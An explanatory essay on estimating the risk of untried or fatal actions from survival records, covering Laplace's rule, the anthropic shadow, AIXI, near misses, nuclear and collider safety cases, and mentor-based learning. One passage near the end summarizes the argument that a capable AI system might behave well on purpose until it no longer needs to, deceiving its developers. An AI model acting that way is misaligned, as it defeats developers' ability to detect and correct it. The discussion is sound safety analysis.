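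*Laplace's rule* turns a run of survivals into an estimate of the risk. It starts from a *uniform prior*, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under that prior, the probability of surviving n trials is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of surviving n + 1 trials is 1/(n + 2). An agent that has survived n trials therefore has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of surviving the next one and 1/(n + 2) of dying in it. The risk of dying is 1/2 on the first trial, about 8% after ten survivals, and 1 in 1,000 after 998.

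The *rule of three* gives a 95% upper bound on p without a prior. The bound is the value of p at which n survivals in a row would happen only 5% of the time, and any higher value counts as implausible. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

The agent has to survive about 3,000 trials to get the bound down to 1 in 1,000. If its true risk is 1 in 1,000, it has a 5% chance of living that long. This follows because the bound excludes exactly those risks that would have killed the agent at least 95% of the time. Even with a true risk of 1 in 10,000, about one agent in four dies before completing the 3,000 trials.

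Laplace's estimate can be too high as well as too low. If each trial carries a true risk of 1 in 1,000, about 63% of agents die within the first 998 trials, while their estimate is still too high. The other 37% underestimate the risk more and more the longer they survive. But none of these agents ever has evidence that the action kills, because a risk of zero fits every survivor's record perfectly.

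Suppose instead that 3,000 people each try the action once and keep count. On average, three of them die. Laplace's rule estimates the risk of death as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k deaths in n trials, so three deaths give an estimate of 4/3,002, or about 1 in 750. The group has made as many trials as the lone agent, but it knows that the action can kill and roughly how often.

The probability that the action is safe enough depends on what the agent believed beforehand, so it can differ from the 95% in the rule of three, though the two are easily confused. Suppose the agent considers only two possibilities, that the action is harmless or that it kills once in 1,000 trials. If it began with even odds, 3,000 survivals should reduce its belief in the danger to about 5%. If it began 99% sure of the danger, it should still be about 83% sure after the same record.

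### Which trials count as alike

Both rules assume that every trial carries the same risk. A thousand safe walks across a frozen lake in January are little evidence that a walk in March will be safe. The assumption also fails for a poison that builds up in the body, because the thousandth dose is more dangerous than the first even if every meal is identical.

The assumption matters most when the agent considers a new kind of action. A forager who has survived 3,000 meals could count an unfamiliar berry as meal 3,001, with a risk of 1 in 3,002, or as the first trial of a new kind of food, with a risk of one half. Neither number is credible, and the record can't show which way of counting is better. The forager must already have some view of which things are similar, and Hume argued that experience cannot justify this prior knowledge.

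Safety engineers have the same difficulty with systems that have run well for years. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* discusses imaginable events that have never occurred, and warns that neglecting them endangers even well-tested, vigilantly maintained systems. A long run without failure shows that a system copes with the conditions it has met, but is much weaker evidence that it would cope with conditions it hasn't met.

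### The anthropic shadow

Some philosophers and scientists think that a record of survival is even weaker evidence than these rules suggest. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that humanity systematically underestimates catastrophes that could have wiped it out, because people can only study the histories of planets where people survived. They called the unobservable part of history the *anthropic shadow*. It is an example of an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave observers.

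Their simplest example is a supervolcanic eruption that has a 1/2 chance of occurring in a given period. If it occurs, humanity survives with probability 1/10. Imagine 2,000 planets like this:

- On 1,000 planets there is no eruption, and people survive on all of them.
- On the other 1,000 there is an eruption, and people survive on 100.

People are left on 1,100 planets, and only 100 of these had an eruption. That is 1 in 11, when the true chance was 1 in 2. Ćirković and colleagues present the ratio of the two, 5.5, as the factor by which observers would underestimate the danger. This factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving an eruption approaches zero. They conclude that for events certain to extinguish humanity, we should have no confidence in probabilities based on history.

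They think the effect may be visible in the record of asteroid impacts. On a chart of known craters by size and age, the corner for large, recent craters is empty. This may be only because no one would be here to draw the chart if a very large impact had happened recently, so the gap may not be evidence that such impacts are rare.

### Is survival evidence of low risk?

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic about the planets but rejects the conclusion. The 5.5 comes from starting with a known eruption rate and working out what survivors will find in their past. But people who study the past already know what they found and are trying to work out the rate. They should therefore also take into account their own survival, which is much more likely if eruptions are rare.

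Suppose a record of 11 periods contains one eruption, and again only one eruption in ten is survivable. The two hypotheses to compare are a high eruption rate of 1/2 per period and a low rate of 1/11.

| | High rate (1/2) | Low rate (1/11) | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 | Low rate, about 281 to 1 |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 0.39 | 0.099 | High rate, about 3.9 to 1 |
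| Both together | 0.00054 | 0.039 | Low rate, about 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a record with one eruption in eleven periods is more typical of the high rate, but survival itself is much stronger evidence for the low rate. Counting eruptions in the ordinary way, ignoring that they can kill, also gives 72 to 1. That count needs no correction because the risk of death shifts the two pieces of evidence by the same factor in opposite directions.

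The two sides therefore disagree about whether survival counts as evidence about the rate or whether observers must take it for granted before they look at the record. If we take survival for granted, only the second row is left and the anthropic shadow is real, but the shadow disappears if we count survival as evidence.

Thomas is right about this, and the general model in *Anthropic Shadow* supports him. The model assumes N possible disasters, with uniform priors on the unknown probabilities that each occurs and that each is lethal. If the observers find k disasters in their past, the formula implies an estimated frequency of (k + 1)/(N + 2), which is Laplace's rule with no adjustment for how deadly the disasters are.

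Thomas argues that we can treat Earth's survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. The strongest objection is that we could not have observed anything else. In Thomas's example, Jack lives on Earth and Jill lives on Mars. Jill would be alive whatever happened on Earth, so she can treat its survival as evidence of this. If Jack knows the same facts about Earth's history, it is hard to see why he should reach a different conclusion just because he lives there.

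We can also test the idea that survival tells you nothing by looking at the choices it leads to. Suppose there are two unfamiliar kinds of berry, one that kills 999 eaters in 1,000 and one that kills one in 1,000, and you don't know which is which. You eat one, survive, and have to eat again. People who stay with the same kind survive both meals about half the time, while people who switch survive both about once in 1,000. Your survival is therefore a reason to prefer the kind you have already eaten, which it couldn't be if it told you nothing. Critics in online forums have made the same argument with two guns. A forager also has less reason than humanity to take survival for granted, because the forager existed before the first bite and could have made a prediction then.

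The anthropic shadow can be defended under two assumptions. First, there are so many inhabited planets that some will have survivors whatever the eruption rate. Second, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who have reached the same date in their planet's history. Someone was then guaranteed to be in your position, so your survival is no longer evidence of a low rate. But this conclusion depends heavily on which observers you include. If the group also contains people who lived at earlier dates, finding yourself at a late date is again evidence that your planet is fairly safe.

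Thomas's argument also assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances in the ordinary way, even when a chance event affects how many people will ever live. Some philosophers would apply that principle only to someone who doesn't yet know who they are, which can lead to different answers. The anthropic shadow is also disputed online, where a commenter on *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025), a discussion of the idea in connection with world politics, compared it to believing that a God-given psychic power protects civilization from extinction.

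If survival counts as evidence, a long history can be quite informative. Humanity has existed for about 200,000 years. Thomas, using a model by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, notes that this favours a natural extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year over one of about 1 in 14,000 by a factor of a million. Our neighbourhood of the universe has lasted about 13.7 billion years without a *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. The average wait for one is probably at least 4.5 billion years, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

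*Survivorship bias* is still a problem when someone picks out survivors after the event. In Thomas's example, a researcher finds ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, since the researcher would have found centenarians anyway. If the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100, that would be impressive evidence. The newcomer who questioned 85 surviving berry-eaters made the same mistake as the researcher, which a lone agent avoids if it keeps its own record from the start.

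### An agent that estimates its own death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied how a learner's estimate of how likely it is to die changes as it keeps surviving. They focused on AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which treats every computable environment as possible.

AIXI predicts its next observation by combining the predictions of many programs. Some of these programs stop producing output, and there is no general way to identify them all in advance. AIXI's probabilities for that observation can therefore add up to less than 100%. For example, it might assign a 60% chance to seeing light and a 30% chance to seeing darkness, leaving 10% unassigned. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 10% as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, because an agent that receives no further observation never acts again.

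An agent that maximizes reward provably treats this kind of death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of zero. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. But if all rewards are negative, death is the best outcome and the agent seeks it. AIXI can do this without any idea of its own body. Whether it could understand that a falling anvil would crush its computer is a separate question, known as the anvil problem.

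Suppose an agent lives in a world where every step carries a 10% risk of death, but thinks it equally likely that it lives in a "safe twin", a world that is identical except that it never kills the agent. Everything the agent experiences while alive fits both worlds, but its survival is less likely in the risky one, so each step it survives makes the safe twin more credible. Its belief in the risky world falls from 50% to about 26% after ten steps and about 1% after 44. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that the agent's belief in the true risky world never rises relative to its belief in the safe twin, and falls whenever the agent survives a real risk.

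This is the same inference that Thomas defends, and it is correct. An outsider who watched the agent survive for ten steps would also reduce their belief in the risky world to 26%. But in the risky world there is a 65% chance that the agent dies within ten steps, and its death would tell the outsider for certain that the world is risky. Averaged over survival and death in that world, the outsider ends up about 74% sure that it is risky. The agent can never become more than 50% sure, because only its own death would increase its belief.

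Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of death on its actual path goes to zero over time, even if the true risk doesn't. But with a constant risk of 10% a step, AIXI will almost surely die long before reaching that limit. The earlier result about the safe twin is the one that matters in practice, because it applies after any number of steps. An agent's estimate of its own risk falls as it survives more danger.

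An agent can keep a correct belief that an action is dangerous if it never tries the action. In the paper's example, AIXI can either take an action that is always safe or jump off a cliff, and it never jumps. Without jumping, it would observe the same things whether the fall was fatal or harmless, so its experience gives it no reason to stop believing that the fall would kill it. But this belief came from its prior. If the cliff were harmless, AIXI would be equally unable to find out, like the agents with dogmatic priors.

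### When harm comes in degrees

An agent can get around this problem mainly by learning from near misses, like the forager who falls ill from a berry and recovers. This works when the mild and fatal harms share a cause, when the mild harm comes first or happens more often, and when the agent can notice it and stop in time.

Asteroid impacts come close to meeting these conditions. Small impacts are far more common than large ones, and they leave craters. Ćirković and colleagues suggest using the smaller craters to estimate how often the largest impacts occur, and comparing the result with the sizes of craters elsewhere in the solar system. But they point out that it is unclear where to start the extrapolation, and that averages over long periods can hide changes in the number of objects hitting Earth. For supervolcanoes, there may have been one severe warning, the Toba eruption 74,000 years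 ago, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. Vacuum decay would come without warning, since it has no mild form that anyone could survive.

Even near misses are hard to interpret without outside knowledge. Suppose an agent survives 100 trials, and in ten of them something goes wrong that could have killed it. If it has no idea how often such an incident is fatal, each near miss raises its estimate of how often incidents happen but lowers its estimate of how often they kill. Under the model of Ćirković and colleagues, with uniform priors for both unknowns, the estimated risk of death in the next trial is (k + 1)/(N + 2) × 1/(k + 2), where N is the number of trials and k the number of near misses. With no near misses in 100 trials, this is about 0.5%. With ten, it is about 0.9%, and it stays below 1% however many of the 100 trials are near misses.

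If the agent knows that half of all such incidents are fatal, the same ten near misses raise the estimate from 0.5% to 5.4%. Near misses are therefore a strong warning only to an agent that knows how often such incidents are fatal. It might learn this from a theory of how the hazard works or from watching others die in similar incidents, but it can't learn it by counting the incidents it survived.

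### Near misses as reassurance

People also tend to draw the wrong lesson from near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that people rated managers whose projects had escaped failure by luck about as highly as managers whose projects had simply succeeded.

In a further experiment, students ran the daily operations of a simulated vehicle, with payoffs that depended on their performance. They could look up estimates of the damage to its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave all of them the same data about failures, but only one group read a final paragraph about earlier near misses. This separates the effect of hearing about near misses from the effect of knowing the failure rate. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* summarizes this line of research as showing that information about near misses can make people see less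 risk and then take more of it.

This differs from the inference that Thomas defends, although the two may look similar. Survival is useful evidence when the risk is unknown, but a few lucky escapes should hardly change an estimate that people have already based on good data about failures.

A small number of survivals is weak evidence. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, foam debris had struck the space shuttle on at least seven launches before a strike led to the loss of *Columbia*. If we treat seven harmless strikes as comparable trials, Laplace's rule gives a risk of 1 in 9 for the next strike. The exact 95% upper bound is about 35%. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few trials.) Those launches didn't prove that foam was harmless, because they were consistent with a one-in-three chance of disaster per strike.

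How people interpret a near miss seems to affect the risks they take afterward. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hurricanes, a cruise and oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated later danger and took more risks. According to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, the researchers call these "resilient" near misses, and contrast them with "vulnerable" ones, which people see as disasters that almost happened. The same event can be seen either way. Tinsley and colleagues mention wells in the Gulf of Mexico that had blowouts which stayed minor by chance. An engineer could take this as evidence that the wells can withstand a blowout, or that the next one may destroy the rig.

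Outside the laboratory the evidence is more mixed. After the Loma Prieta earthquake in California, residents whose homes had escaped serious damage tended to assume that later shocks would also do little harm. But *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, cites some research in which farmers became more cautious after a near miss and some in which they became less cautious. It also cites some evidence that the added caution fades with time.

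## Calculating instead of trying: cases from physics

An agent that can't risk trying an action, and has no milder version of it to learn from, can still try to work out what would happen. The philosopher Karl Popper saw this as a great advantage of having theories. An animal that acts on a false expectation may die of it, but a person can state the expectation, find out by argument that it is false, and drop it. In Popper's phrase, our hypotheses die in our stead. As The New York Review of Books explains his view, people can outlive their failed theories because the theories exist outside their bodies and genes.

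Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, calls a creature that uses this idea "Popperian". It first tests its options in an inner model of the world and discards those that end badly there. A "Skinnerian" creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, instead tries things and repeats whatever is rewarded, which works well unless an early mistake kills it.

The method is only as reliable as the model's predictions about actions the creature has never taken. A creature that avoids a harmless berry because of a wrong prediction misses a meal, but one that eats a deadly berry because the model predicted it was safe dies and can't correct the model.

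### Could a bomb ignite the air?

During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, asked whether a nuclear explosion could set off fusion in the air's nitrogen. If the fusion heated the surrounding air enough to keep going, it might spread through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run such a risk.

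Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the answer in a 1946 report, LA-602. It came a year after the first nuclear test but summarized work that the project had begun earlier. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. The air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei collide and react. It loses energy mainly through electrons, which turn heat into radiation that escapes because air is so transparent.

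Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that the nuclei react whenever they touch, that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), and that all of this energy stays where the reaction took place. Even with these assumptions, they calculated that energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature.

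The margin of safety shrinks as the air gets hotter. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, falls to about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. Only a bomb far bigger than any then planned, with a volume of over 1,000 cubic metres, could heat enough air to that temperature. In a fireball that large, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would add to the margin.

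Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1991 interview, quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". Konopinski and his colleagues were more cautious in the report itself. They called it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but left open a remote chance that the air could burn in some less simple way. They also wanted further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

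This is probably the best example of people rejecting a hypothesis by calculation when testing it could have killed them. It worked partly because the physicists needed only an upper limit on how strongly nitrogen reacts. They could get one from the size of the nucleus and from laws they had tested in survivable experiments. This fits well with Hume's account of how reasoning extends experience to new cases.

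The atmosphere has since survived every nuclear explosion. This is better evidence that air is safe than that the three physicists reasoned correctly, because the atmosphere would also have survived if they had made a serious mistake and air were safe for some other reason.

### Castle Bravo

The designers of the Castle Bravo test had to predict its yield, and their prediction was far too low. The United States detonated the device at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, on 1 March 1954. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory's scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), and the device produced 15. Other accounts give slightly different predictions, such as 6 megatons in the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024).

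Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. *CASTLE BRAVO* (2013), a history of the test from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, estimates that about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. The fallout also contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

For decades, the standard explanation was that the designers had overlooked a reaction in the fuel, lithium deuteride, which is a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. When a neutron strikes the isotope lithium-6, it produces tritium, another form of hydrogen, which fuses readily and releases a great deal of energy. But only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, which gives a version of this explanation. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which the designers supposedly treated as almost inert. A fast enough neutron can also make tritium from lithium-7, and the reaction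 leaves a neutron free to make more.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, reject this explanation. They agree that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. One of the first papers to measure the reaction appeared on the day of the test, and by July the estimated likelihood of the reaction had risen more than sixfold. But when Los Alamos scientists simulated Bravo with modern programs, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, ran an independent check and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how the device's materials behave under extreme conditions, but they add that nobody may ever fully understand the error.

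The overlooked reaction was a persuasive explanation because the designers really hadn't known about it and the timing fitted. They survived, kept records and could repeat their measurements, yet their successors still believed the wrong explanation for about seventy years. Outsiders would probably find it even harder to identify the cause of a mistake that killed everyone involved.

Bravo's yield was more than twice the prediction, an error larger than the smallest safety factor in LA-602, which was 1.6. This doesn't imply that the atmosphere had been in danger, because that factor applied only at temperatures no planned bomb could reach, and only after the physicists had exaggerated the risk at every step. But if they had used their best guesses instead, a margin of 1.6 would have been little protection.

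### Colliders and cosmic rays

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) collides heavy nuclei, such as gold, at nearly the speed of light. Before it opened, some people feared that it might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might convert every nucleus it touched into more strange matter, until it had converted the whole Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek called this "not plausible", but questions about it spread through the media, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts.

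Physicists could not calculate the danger reliably from first principles, because theories of strange matter disagree about whether it is stable and what charge it carries. They relied instead on *cosmic rays*, fast particles that constantly strike everything in space. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and it has survived billions of years of heavy cosmic-ray nuclei hitting the iron in its surface. Some of these nuclei had at least as much energy as a collider's beams.

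Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, applied the same argument to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. They expected each of its two largest detectors to record about 10^17 proton collisions over its lifetime. About 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have struck the Earth since it formed, which is equivalent to roughly a hundred thousand LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has undergone the equivalent of about a billion programmes, and all the stars in the visible universe together about 10^31.

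Physicists recognized a weakness in the comparison. A cosmic ray hits a target that is nearly at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving at great speed and may leave the Earth before doing any harm. A collider's beams meet head-on and can create something slow enough to stay on Earth.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, addressed this problem for microscopic black holes. The LHC could make them only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at very short distances. Such black holes should decay in roughly 10^−27 seconds. Giddings and Mangano considered the arguments for decay very strong, but they also examined what would happen if those arguments were wrong.

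Most of these black holes would start out electrically charged, because the quarks that form them are charged. Ordinary electrical forces would slow a charged black hole, so the Earth would have stopped those made by cosmic rays, and the Sun would have stopped those too heavy for the Earth to stop. Since the Earth and the Sun have lasted for billions of years, stable charged black holes must be harmless.

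That leaves black holes that are stable and somehow lose their charge. Physicists have no consistent theory in which this happens, because the process that would remove the charge depends on much the same principles as the decay. If black holes don't decay, they probably don't lose their charge either. But a neutral black hole from a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth and the Sun, so we can't infer from the survival of either that neutral black holes are safe.

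Giddings and Mangano therefore calculated how fast a neutral black hole made by the LHC would grow if it stayed inside the Earth. The growth rate depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its ordinary strength to the stronger form. If this distance is less than about 200 ångströms (roughly the width of 200 atoms), the black hole would grow too slowly to matter within the lifetime of the solar system, even under the assumptions that make it grow fastest. If the distance is larger, the black hole might destroy the Earth within that time.

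For that case they examined white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. If the distance exceeded about 15 ångströms, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed such stars long before they reached their observed ages, even if the black holes grew as slowly as possible. The two calculations overlap between 15 and 200 ångströms, so together they cover every distance.

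The collider argument depends partly on learning from others, though it is often presented as a triumph of calculation. Stars have already been exposed to the same risk many times, and physicists can see that they survived. The destruction of a white dwarf would not have killed anyone on Earth, so astronomers could have observed it. This makes the evidence much better than a lone agent's own record of survival. Calculation is still needed to show that a white dwarf is similar enough to the Earth in the respects that matter.

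The same method is weaker for vacuum decay. Ellis and colleagues argue that if the LHC could trigger it, cosmic rays would already have done so. But the destruction would spread at the speed of light, so no one could see it happen elsewhere and survive, and the evidence again consists of the observers' own survival.

A simpler calculation can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. In 4gravitons' *LHC Black Hole Reassurance* (2024), a physicist describes having once calculated that a stable black hole falling through the Earth would not even double in size before the stars burned out. The calculation counted only matter that fell directly into the black hole. After a friend found Giddings and Mangano's paper, the physicist admitted that this was too simple. A black hole's gravity can draw in matter from well beyond its edge, so it may grow much faster. The conclusion that the LHC was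 safe still held, but it needed a different argument.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk is really a conditional one. It gives the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X stand for the disaster and A for the argument's being sound. The full probability of disaster is then

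P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.999 × 10^−9 to the overall risk, or about one in a billion. The possibility that it is flawed adds 10^−3 × 10^−3, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk.

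Almost all of this comes from the second term, so refining the calculation hardly helps. If the experts reduced their figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. A second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses would help far more. If it also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million, and the total risk would drop to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case this way, with each argument serving as a backup in case the one before it fails.

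They distinguish errors in calculation, in the model and in the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones, a calculation error that more checking could have caught. Perfect arithmetic would not have corrected Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. Their example of a bad model is Castle Bravo, for which they give the lithium-7 explanation that Bates and Chadwick now reject. Bravo still counts as a failed prediction, but it is no longer clear which kind of error caused it.

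In the RHIC safety case, one analysis used about 30 steps to put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated limit. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety case had left out the observation selection effect behind the anthropic shadow. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year.

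Ord and colleagues treat the omission as a proven flaw. Thomas argues that survival does count as evidence, so the original reasoning may have been better than its critics thought. But if experts can disagree about whether an argument contains a flaw, one in a billion is too low an estimate of the chance that it does.

### How often does calculation fail?

We can't infer from LA-602 and Castle Bravo how often calculation succeeds or fails. Both are famous because of what was at stake or what went wrong, while thousands of ordinary predictions in the same laboratories went unrecorded.

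Ord and colleagues looked for a failure rate in larger samples. One study of a medical database estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Another found that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses figures like these to suggest a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the LHC safety assessment is wrong, and concludes that this chance accounts for most of the upper limit on the risk.

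That is only an upper limit, and probably a very loose one. Most of the errors in the *Nature* sample were slips in rounding or copying, which rarely reverse a conclusion. An error in a safety argument also does not make the experiment itself more dangerous, so the mistake in the 4gravitons calculation did not add to the LHC's risk.

The chance of disaster given a flawed argument is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues give an example in which society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. Since a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the second term of the formula must stay below about 1.5 × 10^−7. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think it too bold to assume a figure this low without further argument.

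But no sample of past cases could supply the figure, since nobody has a record of worlds that ran colliders on bad arguments. It has to come from background beliefs about how likely a disaster was before anyone made the argument, and the formula makes those beliefs explicit but can't replace them. Ord and colleagues say that nobody knows any mechanism by which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so dropping it seems no riskier than holding on to it. For colliders, people had at least proposed mechanisms, though each needed several unlikely assumptions. Someone who thinks those assumptions nearly impossible can reasonably put the figure far below 0.15%, and a more worried person can't refute them with data.

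### Humanity as a lone agent

If a hazard could kill everyone, humanity is in the position of the lone berry-taster. Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error can't work for such risks, because no one would be left to learn from the error. People built their institutions and habits of caution through long experience with dangers that some of them survived, such as wars, epidemics and industrial accidents. Bostrom thought that humanity would have to foresee dangers that could kill everyone and act before experiencing them.

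Stars can provide evidence in place of other civilizations when the danger comes from particle collisions, because nature produces the same collisions everywhere. Most new technologies have no such natural counterpart.

In 2022, Yudkowsky applied the point to AI. If developers build a system capable enough to kill everyone and its aims are wrong, they can't try again, so they have to succeed on what he called the "first critical try". With unlimited retries, people would eventually find methods that work. He accepted that weaker systems can supply plenty of information beforehand, but doubted that it would carry over to stronger ones. For example, a weak system may be unable to deceive its developers, but a stronger one might behave well on purpose until it no longer needed to, and developers might not discover the problem until it was too late to fix.

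Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied the same year. Christiano agreed that the first critical try has to succeed, but argued that researchers can still learn from experiments and failures before it, by producing milder versions of the same problems in the laboratory and testing remedies on them. In Christiano's view, the lack of retries is a bigger problem for institutions than for science, because nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they go ahead. For risk estimates in general, Ord and colleagues similarly recommend that if a theory predicts small disasters as well as large ones, people check it against how often the small ones happen.

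Christiano is right that failures in weaker systems can be informative, but how informative depends on whether anyone understands how the weaker system relates to the stronger one. Physicists had good reason to expect strangelets to be even less likely at the LHC than at RHIC, because LHC collisions would be at least as hot and would contain a lower density of the particles that strangelets need. Ellis and colleagues compared making a strangelet under such conditions to making an ice cube in a furnace. RHIC's measurements matched this account closely, so its years of safe operation were relevant to the LHC.

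The designers of Castle Bravo had less evidence to work from. The United States had tested a large thermonuclear device in 1952, but it used liquid deuterium, and Bravo used a new solid fuel. The designers made a large error about Bravo despite the earlier success.

No theory of how an AI system's aims change with its abilities is as well tested as the physicists' account of particle production. AI researchers can study a weak system's failures and may learn something that applies to stronger systems, but they have much less reason to expect that a stronger system will behave well because a weak one does.

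## Theorems about learners who can ask or watch others

An agent that can neither try an action safely nor calculate its effects may still be able to ask someone who knows. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out how much a learner gains from a mentor and how often it has to ask.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

In each round of their model, the learner sees a situation, described by n measurements, and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the learner does the same. The payoff for a round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximize the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

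Suppose every payoff is 0.999. By the usual measure this is excellent, since the learner's average shortfall is only 0.001 per round. But its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance, it would need to keep the risk per round to about 1 in 100,000.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of surviving all the rounds minus the learner's. If the mentor is perfectly safe, the learner with a 37% chance of surviving has a regret of 0.63. Sublinear regret, the usual goal, is too weak here. A learner that made 1,000 fatal mistakes in a million rounds would have a tiny average loss, but it would not survive the first mistake. Plaut and his co-authors therefore require the total regret to go to zero as the number of rounds grows. A learner can achieve this by being more careful from the start when it has more rounds to survive.

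In this model, the learner never sees its payoffs and gets information only from the mentor's answers. Similarly, someone who crosses a road safely doesn't find out whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million.

### Ask constantly or almost certainly fail

The first theorem shows that if the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. In that worst case, the learner almost certainly fails where the mentor would certainly have survived.

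To see why, suppose the situation is the size of a berry, measured from 0 to 1, and the learner can boil the berry or dry it. The proof divides this range into many narrow sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which method is safe throughout. The other method is most dangerous in the middle of the section and harmless at its edges, so berries of similar size always carry similar risks. The learner can't use an answer about one section to work out which method is safe in another.

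With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 chances to ask, a learner has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. It therefore makes about 450,000 wrong choices, and it has no way of noticing them. If the risk can change by no more than the size does, the wrong method kills at most once in 20,000 times, and on average once in 40,000. Each mistake is nearly harmless, but together they leave the learner a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving.

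### When asking works

The positive theorem needs two assumptions. One is local generalization, the idea that advice about one situation carries over to similar ones. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in situation x, and let m(x) be what the mentor would do there. For any other situation x′, the assumption is

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

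If L is 0.1, for example, using advice about a situation 0.01 away adds at most 1 in 1,000 to the risk. The learner doesn't need to know L. But if a wrong action could mean certain death however similar the situation is to one the learner has asked about, the learner would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee that without asking too often.

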